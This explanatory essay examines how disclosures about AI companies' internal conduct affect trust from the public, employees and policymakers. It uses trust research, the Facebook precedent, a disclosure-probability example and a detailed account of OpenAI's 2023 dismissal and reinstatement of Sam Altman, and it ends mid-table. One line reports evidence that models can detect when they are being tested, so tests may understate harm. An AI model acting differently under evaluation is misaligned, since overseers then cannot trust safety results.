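# How revelations about internal conduct affect trust in frontier AI developers

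## What it means to trust an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which makes Llama; and xAI, which makes Grok.

All of these companies publish statements about the safety of their systems, but outsiders can check only some of them. Since November 2023, disclosures have shown the public how several of the companies make decisions, treat staff and report mistakes. Whether these disclosures change trust in a developer, and whether they change it more than product quality does, depends first on what trusting a developer involves.

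### What outsiders have to take on trust

Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests whether it could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It then publishes the results in a system card, a report on tests, risks and safeguards that accompanies the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, relied on several system cards as evidence that the risks were growing. In February 2025 OpenAI had reported "Medium" risk for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Each company stood to gain from releasing its model, defined the risk levels itself and published its own results.

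Incident reports require more trust than test results do. If a model misbehaves inside a company, outsiders mostly learn of it when the company announces it or an insider talks, and they cannot count the incidents that nobody mentioned.

Developers also make promises about the future, including promises to slow down or stop. The best example is in OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, treats this commitment as one of the company's main safeguards. But nobody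 can test it in advance, and the wording leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to qualify.

### Trust and its grounds

The definition of trust that best suits this situation comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The first party expects the second to do something that matters to it, and accepts the risk whether or not it can monitor or control what the second does. Trusting an AI company therefore means being willing to depend on a developer whose actions one cannot fully check. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman were describing one person's trust in another at work, and they warned that their propositions might not hold elsewhere. Applying the model to a company and the public is a stretch, but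 the main elements are present: something to lose, an identifiable other party, and limited means of checking.

In one model, trust depends partly on the temperament of the person who trusts and partly on three qualities they see in the other party.

*Ability* is skill at the task in question, and skill at one task does not necessarily carry over to another. OpenAI's o3 model performed at gold-medal level on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. This is good evidence that OpenAI can build models that write programs, but much weaker evidence that it can find out whether the same model would help someone make a pathogen.

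*Integrity* means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Most people would not credit a firm with integrity in this sense for openly and consistently putting profit above everything. Integrity depends mainly on whether a firm's actions match its words. In February 2025 Anthropic wrote that its next model might well need the stricter safeguards it had tied to models able to give novices significant help with weapons. In May it reported that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. This action was consistent with the earlier statement, although outsiders know of both from Anthropic's own publications.

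*Benevolence* is concern for the people affected, apart from any profit motive. When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it limited their returns and assigned everything above the limit to a nonprofit. It said this would ensure that most of the value it created would benefit everyone.

These qualities can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues also argued that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" A person may sensibly trust a developer to produce working code but distrust its account of a security breach.

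### Faults in products and facts about conduct

Two kinds of bad news can lower trust in a developer. A *product failure* is a fault in what a released or tested system does, regardless of how the developer behaved. A *conduct revelation* is new public information about how a developer makes decisions, treats staff, keeps promises or reports risks.

One event can involve both a product failure and a conduct revelation. Suppose a company releases a chatbot that advises a user to take ten times the safe dose of a painkiller. The user's family complains, and a newspaper obtains a memo in which a tester reported the same answer two weeks before the launch. Her managers had read the memo and kept the launch date. The chatbot's advice is a product failure, while the memo is a conduct revelation and would have been one even if no user had ever asked about painkillers. Most people would learn of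 both from the same news story, so a poll taken the following week could not separate their effects on trust.

The distinction matters because people learn different things from the two. In the 1995 model, the outcome of trusting someone affects the next judgement of their ability, integrity and benevolence, and after a bad outcome the person who trusted them has to decide which of these to blame. The wrong dose by itself looks like a lack of ability, which a company can fix with a better AI model. Once the memo is public, readers have reason to blame the company's integrity or its benevolence towards users, which a better AI model would not fix.

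### Why safety is harder to judge than quality

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or a piece of code can judge the result by trying it, but cannot tell from it whether the developer tested the model for six days or six months. Months without a disaster are also weak evidence of careful testing, because the dangers that most worry specialists would be rare even in a carelessly tested system.

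Full access to the test results would not remove the difficulty either. Bommasani and colleagues described the methods for testing models in 2025 as "nascent and ad hoc". They also cited evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a test may understate the harm a model could do after release. Their review found too little public information in several areas, including safety practices and testing before release. As precedents, they cited tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research, and energy companies, whose internal documents described climate risks, though they said they did not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies. They drew the lesson "trust but verify", which meant using the industry's expertise while having someone independent check its claims.

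*Safety credibility* is narrower than trust. It is the degree to which informed outsiders believe a developer's statements about risks, tests and incidents. They can believe those statements without placing much trust in the developer. For example, a regulator who believes a system card because an outside laboratory repeated the tests is relying on the laboratory and hardly needs to trust the developer.

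Where no such check exists, outsiders cannot inspect the test, so they judge the company by its conduct, such as whether it kept its last promise and what happened to the employee who objected. This is reasonable but fallible, because how well a company's leaders get along may not reflect how carefully it runs tests. A revelation should lower belief in a safety claim more when the conduct is more directly related to that claim, so a memo about a rushed test should count for more than a dispute over pay, which may not be relevant at all.

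### Three audiences and how to measure their trust

The public, the employees and the policymakers see different parts of a developer, and they have different things to withdraw from it.

| Audience | What it can observe | What it can do when trust falls | What researchers can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, including customers | The product itself, and news about the company | Stop using the product, protest, press politicians to act | Poll answers, app deletions, cancelled subscriptions |
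| Employees | Decisions from the inside, often only those near their own team | Object internally, resign, speak out | Resignations, open letters, public testimony |
| Policymakers | Published documents, testimony, and whatever the law lets them demand | Investigate, legislate, sue | Subpoenas, bills, lawsuits |

Adding these counts together would be a mistake. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman thought researchers should measure trust by measuring willingness directly, and a poll answer comes closest to doing that. But the respondent gives up nothing by answering, and the answer's value depends on the quality of the question. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 31% were "worried" about generative AI and 17% "pessimistic", while 27% were "optimistic" and 11% "excited". Those figures measure feelings about a technology, not about any one company. Polls that name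 companies often report *net trust*, the share of respondents who trust a company minus the share who distrust it.

A customer may delete a developer's app for reasons other than lost trust, such as a better or cheaper rival or friends who are leaving. Continued use does not necessarily show trust either. Mayer and colleagues noted that people cooperate with parties they do not trust when they lack alternatives. In their model, a person takes a risk when their trust exceeds the danger they perceive in that situation. Someone with very little trust in a developer may therefore keep using its chatbot for recipes, where not much can go wrong.

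Employees who resign give up far more than users who delete an app, and they see more of the company's conduct. But few employees resign, some of those who do have an attractive offer elsewhere, and those who keep quiet may have signed contracts that forbid criticism. A subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify, shows that an official has chosen to check instead of taking the company's word. In the 1995 model, this sort of monitoring is a refusal to take a risk on the other party. However, checking is also a regulator's ordinary work, and officials can have political reasons for starting an inquiry or for not pursuing one.

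*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 that asked separately about trust in AI companies, AI technology and government. Support for restrictions such as slowing AI development or banning advanced systems was lower among people who trusted the companies more and higher among people who trusted government more. A loss of trust in the companies might therefore increase support for regulation, but the survey covered only one year, so it cannot show whether people who lose trust in a developer change their minds about regulation.

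### OpenAI's board before November 2023

OpenAI's legal structure gave outsiders a reason to trust the company beyond its promises. A board of directors oversaw the business and had the power and the duty to put the public ahead of profit. The first major revelation concerned this board.

The founders, among them Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, set OpenAI up in 2015 as a nonprofit living on donations. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, which in OpenAI's case was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Charter puts it more grandly: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." (A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to serve someone else's interests ahead of one's own.)

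Donations came to about $130 million, and the founders concluded that they would need billions for computing power. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

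The board also had the last word on AGI itself. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe how it would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point the commercial licences of Microsoft, by far the largest investor, would cease to apply to the new technology. Microsoft put billions into OpenAI without receiving a seat on the board. Investors in an ordinary company, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, usually have some say over strategy through board seats or governance rights. (OpenAI replaced much of this in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit foundation now appoints the directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, whose investors hold conventional shares. Under terms that Not for Private Gain (2026) describes, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required those directors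 to weigh only the mission in decisions about safety and security.)

Sam Altman used OpenAI's old structure as a reason to trust the company. In May 2023 he told Congress that the structure "ensures it remains focused on [its] long-term mission", and he listed the nonprofit's control, the profit caps and the board's independent majority among its safeguards.

By that November the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They were one short of the majority that Altman had described. BBC News' *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* reported that decisions went by majority, so four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive. The three independent directors therefore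 needed an insider to join them.

Few people could overrule such a vote. Under bylaws from 2016, a majority of directors could add or remove members. A state attorney general can typically sue the directors of a nonprofit who neglect their duties, as the Harvard Law Review's 2025 chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes, so The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman sacking* slightly overstated the case when it called the board "answerable only to itself" because of those bylaws. Anthropic's arrangement has a similar gap in accountability. A trust with a safety mission holds special shares that entitle it to elect three of the company's five directors, but according to Anthropic's lawyers, the right to sue the trustees belongs to the company and its larger stockholders. Stockholders have little reason to sue trustees for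 permitting something unsafe and profitable.

OpenAI's directors had the formal power to stop almost anything, but in Fan and Nguyen's judgement they had few means of checking a dominant chief executive and no clear lines of accountability to anyone outside. The directors also depended on him and his colleagues for much of what they knew about the company. Microsoft supplied the computing power, and the researchers who could build the models held equity that would gain value if the business grew.

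## What earlier research predicts about broken trust

By November 2023 researchers had spent three decades measuring how people lose trust in organisations and in one another. They had mostly studied nuclear plants, food companies, consumer brands and job applicants, so their findings apply to AI developers only by analogy. Some of the findings also conflict with each other.

### Bad news outweighs good news

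The best-known result comes from Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*. He gave 103 students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant near their homes and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. The bad items lowered trust much more than the good ones raised it. The only good item with a substantial effect described a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down. Slovic called this the asymmetry principle, meaning that trust is easier to destroy than to create. One reason he gave is that bad events tend to be specific and visible, while good management mostly means that accidents don't happen. He did not attribute the asymmetry to public ignorance or irrationality.

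Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same asymmetry when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. It also seems to hold inside organisations. Conchie and Burns, in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organizations*, surveyed 393 student nurses about risks at work. Open communication raised the nurses' trust in the people managing those risks, but bad news lowered it by more.

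These were reactions to imagined news, and people may not predict their own reactions well. There is also no obvious way to match good and bad news for size, since it is hard to think of good news as big as a cover-up at a nuclear plant. So the asymmetry may partly reflect the items that researchers chose.

### Failures of skill and failures of honesty

For ability, one of the three grounds of trust, the asymmetry appears to be reversed. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, explain this by what people assume about skill and honesty. People assume that an unskilled person cannot perform brilliantly, so they take one brilliant performance as good evidence of skill and a later flop as an off day. They also assume that a dishonest person will often tell the truth when it pays or when someone is watching, so one honest act proves little. But they assume that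 an honest person would not cheat at all, so a single case of cheating counts heavily.

If this holds for AI, a developer that has once built the best model available would keep its reputation for skill through a bad release or two, but one that has once falsified a test result would get little credit for the accurate results it published before.

Kim and colleagues tested part of this with a video. Participants played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched an interview in which the recruiter mentioned an accusation from the applicant's last job that she had filed a return understating a client's capital gains. Some participants heard that she had not known the tax rules, and others heard that she had understated the gains deliberately.

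In a pilot with 71 undergraduates, both accusations made participants less willing to hire the applicant before she had responded. On a seven-point scale, willingness fell from 5.28 to 3.26 when she was accused of ignorance and from 4.84 to 2.00 when she was accused of dishonesty. The second drop is larger, but Kim and colleagues tested each drop separately, not the difference between them.

The accusation of dishonesty at first lowered the applicant's competence rating too, from 5.57 to 3.68. In the main experiment, different participants rated her after she had responded, and they put her competence at about 5.7 whether she had apologised or denied the accusation. They rated her integrity at only 2.73 after an apology. They had apparently concluded that she was a capable accountant who cheated. Customers could similarly decide that an AI developer is competent but dishonest.

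*The path dependence of organizational reputation* (Mishina, Block and Mannor, 2012) extended the argument from people to firms. The paper is theoretical and draws on earlier psychology, with no experiment of its own. It separates a firm's reputation for capability, meaning the quality of what it does, from its reputation for character, meaning how people expect it to behave. Demonstrations of skill mostly shape the reputation for capability, and scandals mostly shape the reputation for character. In *Bad Rap Against Your Reputation?* (Hardy, 2012), Emily Block compares an occasional failure of capability to a single B from a student who has always got As, which leads nobody to conclude that the student has become stupid. A bad reputation for character is harder to lose, and boasting about good works does not help, because people interpret the boast in light of the scandal.

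In a related argument from 2006, Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist distinguished trust, which rests on a judgement about another party's values, from confidence, which rests on its past performance. They argued that people's beliefs about a company's morals affect how they interpret its performance more than its performance affects those beliefs. If that holds for AI developers, releasing a better model should do little to improve trust in a company that people think is dishonest.

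### Apology, denial and silence

In the main experiments by Kim and colleagues, the accused applicant either apologised, accepting responsibility and promising it would not happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics. The first experiment, with 200 students, left her guilt uncertain. The second, with 444, added a ruling from the accountancy board that found her guilty or cleared her. Average willingness to hire her, out of seven, was as follows.

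| Applicant's response and later evidence | Accused of not knowing the rules | Accused of deliberate misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Apologised, no ruling | 4.56 | 3.57 |
| Denied, no ruling | 4.22 | 4.45 |
| Apologised, found guilty | 4.21 | 4.07 |
| Denied, found guilty | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| Apologised, cleared | 5.20 | 4.38 |
| Denied, cleared | 5.31 | 5.67 |

When there was no ruling on guilt, an apology worked somewhat better than a denial if the accusation was ignorance, and a denial worked better if it was dishonesty. Kim and colleagues explain that an apology both confirms guilt and promises improvement. People believe the promise when the problem was skill, but they give more weight to the confession when the problem was honesty.

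When the applicant was found guilty, denial lowered participants' willingness to hire her by more than a point, whichever accusation she faced. But an applicant guilty of deliberate misreporting scored almost the same for integrity whether she had apologised (2.63) or falsely denied it (2.72). Kim and colleagues worried that people punish a false denial of dishonesty hardly more than an honest admission, which would make lying worth a try. The main exception in their own data was willingness to hire, which was the decision participants were there to make.

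The rows with a guilty verdict more closely match most conduct revelations at AI companies, because these revelations often come with documents. For example, OpenAI apologized in 2024 for the terms it had put to departing staff. On this evidence, an apology in such cases would probably work better than a denial, but it probably would not convince people that the company is honest.

Research on companies complicates that conclusion. *Effectiveness of corporate responses to brand crises* (Dutta and Pullig, 2011) compared three responses: denial, an explanation that makes the offence seem less serious, and corrective action, in which the company accepts responsibility and promises to prevent a repeat. It tested each on performance crises, such as a car that accelerates by itself, and on values crises, such as child labour in a clothing factory. According to a summary by Baylor University (2011),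 where Pullig worked, corrective action worked best after a performance crisis, but making the offence seem less serious worked just as well after a values crisis. Denial worked worst in both cases, even when the allegation was false.

This contradicts the finding of Kim and colleagues that denial helps against an unproven charge of dishonesty. One possible reason is that their students were judging a stranger, a job applicant, on hearsay and gave her the benefit of the doubt. Pullig suggested that consumers are more sceptical of companies' statements than of media accounts, and AI developers are more like Pullig's companies than like a job applicant. But the difference between individuals and companies doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Fuoli et al., in *Denial outperforms apology*, reported that denial did more than apology to repair trust in an organisation despite strong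 evidence of guilt. These studies therefore don't settle how a company should answer a charge of dishonesty.

In two laboratory studies with participants from two countries, *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found that refusing to comment was a poor response to both sorts of accusation. Like an apology, it doesn't dispel suspicion of guilt, and like a denial, it doesn't signal reform.

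Real companies also have options that these experiments did not include. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the institution behind it. Besides denying responsibility or playing down the harm, institutions restricted people's means of challenging them, avoided scrutiny, or made strategic concessions. Mishina and colleagues suggested similar tactics in their advice to managers. For a scandal about character, they proposed undermining the source of the damaging information and "blocking its wide dissemination". An AI company that followed this advice would give outsiders a reason to suspect that it was hiding problems in other areas where it had said nothing.

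### People read the news through the trust they already have

Large companies often remain trusted, even though the asymmetry principle implies that trust is fragile. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) examined why trust persists. Two surveys, one about nuclear power and one about the food supply, gave people good and bad news and compared those who already trusted the industry with those who did not. The distrustful group reported less trust than the trusting group after both good and bad news. In the nuclear survey, the distrustful group also rated both kinds of news as less positive than the trusting group did, and found the bad news more informative than the good.

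Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, similarly found that people trust news that fits the attitudes they already hold, and that news about an organisation's policies affects trust more than news of single events. A contract term that a company gives every departing employee might therefore do more harm to trust than one manager's bad decision, even if the manager's decision attracts more press coverage.

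Prior trust and asymmetry can both affect how a person reacts to bad news. Someone who trusts a company may discount the first bad story and still lose more trust from it than they would gain from a good one. Because distrust persists, a poll taken after a scandal at an AI company will find many people who distrust the company, including some who already did. Only a comparison with an earlier poll can separate them from the people who lost trust after the scandal.

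### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

The closest large precedent is Facebook. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. The company had known about the transfer since December 2015 and had not told the affected users. Facebook's service worked the same as it had before the reports, so the revelation was almost purely about the company's conduct.

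Facebook users' stated trust in the company fell sharply. In 2017, 79% of users surveyed by the Ponemon Institute, a privacy research firm, agreed that Facebook was committed to protecting their privacy. In April 2018, after Mark Zuckerberg had apologised to Congress, 28% did.

Facebook use barely changed. The company reported an average of 1.40 billion daily users worldwide in December 2017 and 1.47 billion in June 2018. In the United States and Canada, where the story was biggest, the number stayed at about 185 million. Surveys by the Pew Research Center gave mixed evidence. In mid-2018, 42% of adult American users said they had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year, and 26% said they had deleted the app from their phones. But 69% of American adults used Facebook in early 2019, compared with 68% a year before.

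The Ponemon question probably exaggerates the loss of trust, because it was about privacy, the subject of the scandal. Pew's question covered twelve months, some of them before the story broke. Even allowing for both problems, trust fell more than use did. Officials reacted more strongly than users, and in July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion.

Leaving Facebook meant losing touch with friends who remained, whereas someone who leaves ChatGPT for Claude or Gemini loses some saved conversations and a few habits. A scandal should therefore reduce chatbot use more than it reduced Facebook use.

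### How much silence is worth

A revelation can change what a reasonable person believes about safety even when it contains no news about any model. Arithmetic shows how.

Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of a serious incident in a given year, and people believe it would disclose such an incident 95% of the time. In 1,000 such years, 800 would have no incident and 200 would have one. The company would disclose 190 of those incidents and hide 10. It would therefore announce nothing in 810 years, 10 of which had a hidden incident. If the company announces nothing this year, the chance that it is hiding an incident is 10/810, or 1.2%.

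Now people conclude from a leaked memo that the company would disclose only half of its incidents. It would hide 100 of the 200, leaving 900 silent years, so the chance that a silent year hides an incident rises to 100/900, or 11.1%. That is nine times the earlier chance, although neither the product nor the rate of incidents has changed. In general, if *p* is the chance of an incident and *d* is the chance that the company discloses it, the chance that a silent year hides an incident is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). When *d* is zero, silence carries no information and the chance returns to the original 20%.

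The example assumes that companies never announce incidents that did not happen, and that nobody else reveals hidden ones. If journalists or insiders exposed half of what the company hid, 50 hidden incidents would remain in 850 silent years, or 5.9%, so protecting people who speak out has a measurable value in this example. It also assumes that the memo does not change the estimate of *p*. Readers might reasonably suspect that a company that hides incidents also has more of them. With *p* at 30%, the figure after the memo would be 17.6%. In practice, outsiders can only guess at *d*.

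A small extension produces Slovic's asymmetry without any bias in the audience, so people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly may be reasoning well. Suppose a developer is either candid, disclosing 95% of its incidents, or evasive, disclosing 50%, and an observer is initially 90% sure it is candid. Then a newspaper exposes an incident the company had hidden. Evasive companies hide 50% of their incidents, ten times the 5% that candid ones hide. If hidden incidents are equally likely to leak from either type, the observer's odds that the company is candid fall from 9 to 1 down to 0.9 to 1, or about 47%. A voluntary disclosure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.9 (95% against 50%), so the company would need four of them to regain the observer's original level of trust.

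### Predictions for each audience

These studies suggest that a conduct revelation should reduce the public's stated trust in a developer more than a product failure would, and that use should fall by less than trust does. A fair test must compare events of similar seriousness and publicity, because any theory would predict that a front-page scandal does more damage than an obscure software bug.

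Employees' reactions are harder to predict, because they may already know about conduct that is news to the public. Their trust should fall most when they learn something the company had kept from them too. If they already knew, some of them probably objected or left before the story came out.

None of the experiments above tested legislators or regulators, so the prediction for them rests on the arithmetic. An official who can no longer rely on a company's silence has reason to compel disclosure or pay someone to check. Such checks can also stand in for trust. Zheng et al. (2023), in *When Does Competence Matter*, found that assurance from the situation may substitute for good character when people decide whether to rely on someone's competence. This fits with the only piece of good news that moved Slovic's students, which was a citizens' board with the power to close the plant.

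| Audience | Prediction | Evidence that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Public: stated trust | Trust in the named company falls further after a conduct revelation than after a comparable product failure, and is slower to recover | Polls fall as far after product failures, or return to their earlier level within a few months of a revelation |
| Public: use | Use falls by less than stated trust, and by more than it did at Facebook | Users leave in proportion to the loss of trust and stay away, or no fall appears even though rivals are easy to switch to |
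| Employees | Those who resign or speak out in protest cite broken promises or concealment more often than faults in models | Protests follow faulty products as often as they follow broken promises |
| Policymakers | Concealment prompts more demands for documents and outside checks than an equally serious incident that the company reported promptly | Promptly reported harms prompt as many subpoenas, bills and lawsuits |
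| All three | After proven misconduct, an apology without any new outside check leaves trust below its earlier level | Trust recovers fully after an apology alone |

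## November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses and reinstates Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The public learned that the directors responsible for overseeing Altman no longer believed what he told them, but the board disclosed almost nothing about his conduct. The revelation was still almost entirely about conduct, since nothing had gone wrong with ChatGPT and Microsoft said the change would not affect its partnership with OpenAI.

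### The five days

At noon that Friday, Altman joined a video meeting at the board's request, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told him he was fired. Sutskever had given the three independent directors the fourth vote they needed. The board had left its chairman, Greg Brockman, out of the meeting. Soon afterwards, Sutskever told Brockman that he had been removed from the board, and Brockman resigned from the company the same day. O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, took this sequence of events from Brockman's posts.

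The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its announcement was that the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no examples, and the company declined to answer questions about what he had failed to disclose. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

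An internal memo leaked on Saturday ruled out "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and blamed a breakdown in communications. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* relied on one person familiar with the directors' views, who said no single incident had led to the decision. The directors had come to doubt that Altman was being candid and felt they could not oversee the safe development of AI if they could not trust what he told them.

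By Sunday, Murati was trying to rehire Altman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear then threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported 505 signatories early in the day and more than 700 by the afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day, although other reports gave the size of the staff only as "roughly 770". Sutskever was among the signatories.

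The two sides reached an agreement on November 21, and Altman formally returned as chief executive on November 29. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

### Why most of the staff backed Altman

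The letter showed more clearly what employees thought of the board than whether they considered Altman honest. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, the staff argued that the directors were incapable of carrying out their duties. The board had questioned Altman's integrity, and an employee could have signed the letter while also suspecting that he sometimes misled people.

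Loyalty was clearly part of the reason employees backed Altman. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, resigned on the Friday, before there was a letter to sign. They gave up more than the people who signed on Monday, when Microsoft had already promised a position to everyone at OpenAI. After that promise, threatening to leave carried little risk, and as the number of signatures passed 500 and then 700, not signing probably became more awkward than signing.

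Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They owned equity and were waiting for a planned sale in which they could turn some of it into cash. The sale would be worth little to them if the company fell apart, and Altman's return was the most obvious way to prevent that. After he came back, OpenAI gave employees an extra month to opt in. The sale can't fully explain their support for him, though, because it gave them no reason to disbelieve the board. Nobody has published a breakdown of signatures on the letter demanding his return by size of shareholding, which would help to separate financial motives from loyalty.

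The board's failure to give reasons probably mattered at least as much. Shear, who had only just arrived, also wanted to see evidence. Employees had to weigh an unexplained accusation against their own experience of Altman, and the leaked memo had already ruled out the kinds of misconduct that might have changed their minds. The accusation looked weaker still when employees saw Murati trying to bring Altman back in November. It emerged later that she had supplied most of the evidence against him.

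The board also gave employees reason to doubt that it cared about them. In a meeting that weekend, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Her reply followed from OpenAI's Charter, which put humanity ahead of the company, and Fortune (2023) reported that she defended it in December. To employees, her reply meant that a director would accept the loss of their jobs and shares for reasons she had not explained.

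According to Axios, OpenAI's directors expected an outside campaign for Altman but not near-unanimous opposition from the staff. Sutskever later testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

Ferrin, Kim and colleagues' experiments on silence involved accused parties who refused to comment, but at OpenAI the directors who had accused Altman were the ones who refused, and it hurt them. Within five days, three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him had agreed to leave the board.

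### A poll at the end of November

The only survey evidence from the weeks after the crisis is weak. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that advocates regulation, polled 1,238 registered American voters online on November 29 and 30, with a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points. In AIPI's *New Poll*, 59% thought the "leadership chaos at OpenAI" increased the need for government regulation of AI, and 13% thought it reduced the need.

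Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large, but the poll has other problems. The institute was founded to show politicians that voters want AI regulated, and if the question used the word "chaos", it encouraged the answer the institute hoped for. There was also no earlier poll to compare it with, so the 59% may include few people who changed their minds.

The question also didn't measure trust in OpenAI. Respondents who thought Altman was dishonest and respondents who thought the board was reckless could have given the same answer. The 59% figure shows at most that many voters saw the episode as a reason for outside control, whichever side they blamed. It doesn't establish the claim by Daniel Colson, the institute's executive director, that the public was telling the industry it should not be trusted to make its own technology safe.

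### The law firm's review

On December 8, 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the results on March 8, 2024, and published a summary of a few paragraphs.

The firm found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board had led to the dismissal. It found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the decision had not come from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.

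WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement of November 17 "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This confirms that the directors dismissed Altman because they believed he had not been candid, but not that they were right. WilmerHale's finding that his conduct did not *mandate* removal also leaves open whether the conduct was bad enough to justify removal.

OpenAI never published the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024). Outsiders had to rely on the company's own summary of the investigation into whether Altman told the truth, so they do not know which of his statements the directors thought were false, what he said in reply, or whether the lawyers believed him.

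The committee's independence is also open to question. Its members, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back, and the staff letter had proposed Taylor as a director. Sutskever later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but said he was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

The vote that followed is better evidence for Altman. The board unanimously declared that he and Brockman were the right leaders, and its members still included D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman four months earlier. D'Angelo may have decided that the accusations were wrong, or that OpenAI could not do without Altman even if they were right. The announcement does not show which, and the difference matters because D'Angelo had seen more of the evidence than almost anyone who has spoken publicly.

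Toner and McCauley had given their accounts to the lawyers and did not retract them. In a joint statement in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024), they wrote that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The new board added three directors, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, all of which were checks inside the company.

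### Toner's account of May 2024

In a podcast interview six months after the crisis, Toner gave examples for the first time. Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) reported most of them, and Fortune (2024) reported her complaint about the dispute over her paper.

| Toner's allegation | Reply from OpenAI or its new directors |
|---|---|
| The board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. | Taylor and Summers said ChatGPT began as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. |
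| Altman did not tell the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. | OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name temporarily, to save time, and that he had no financial interest in it. |
| On several occasions he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. | Taylor pointed to the review's finding that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. |
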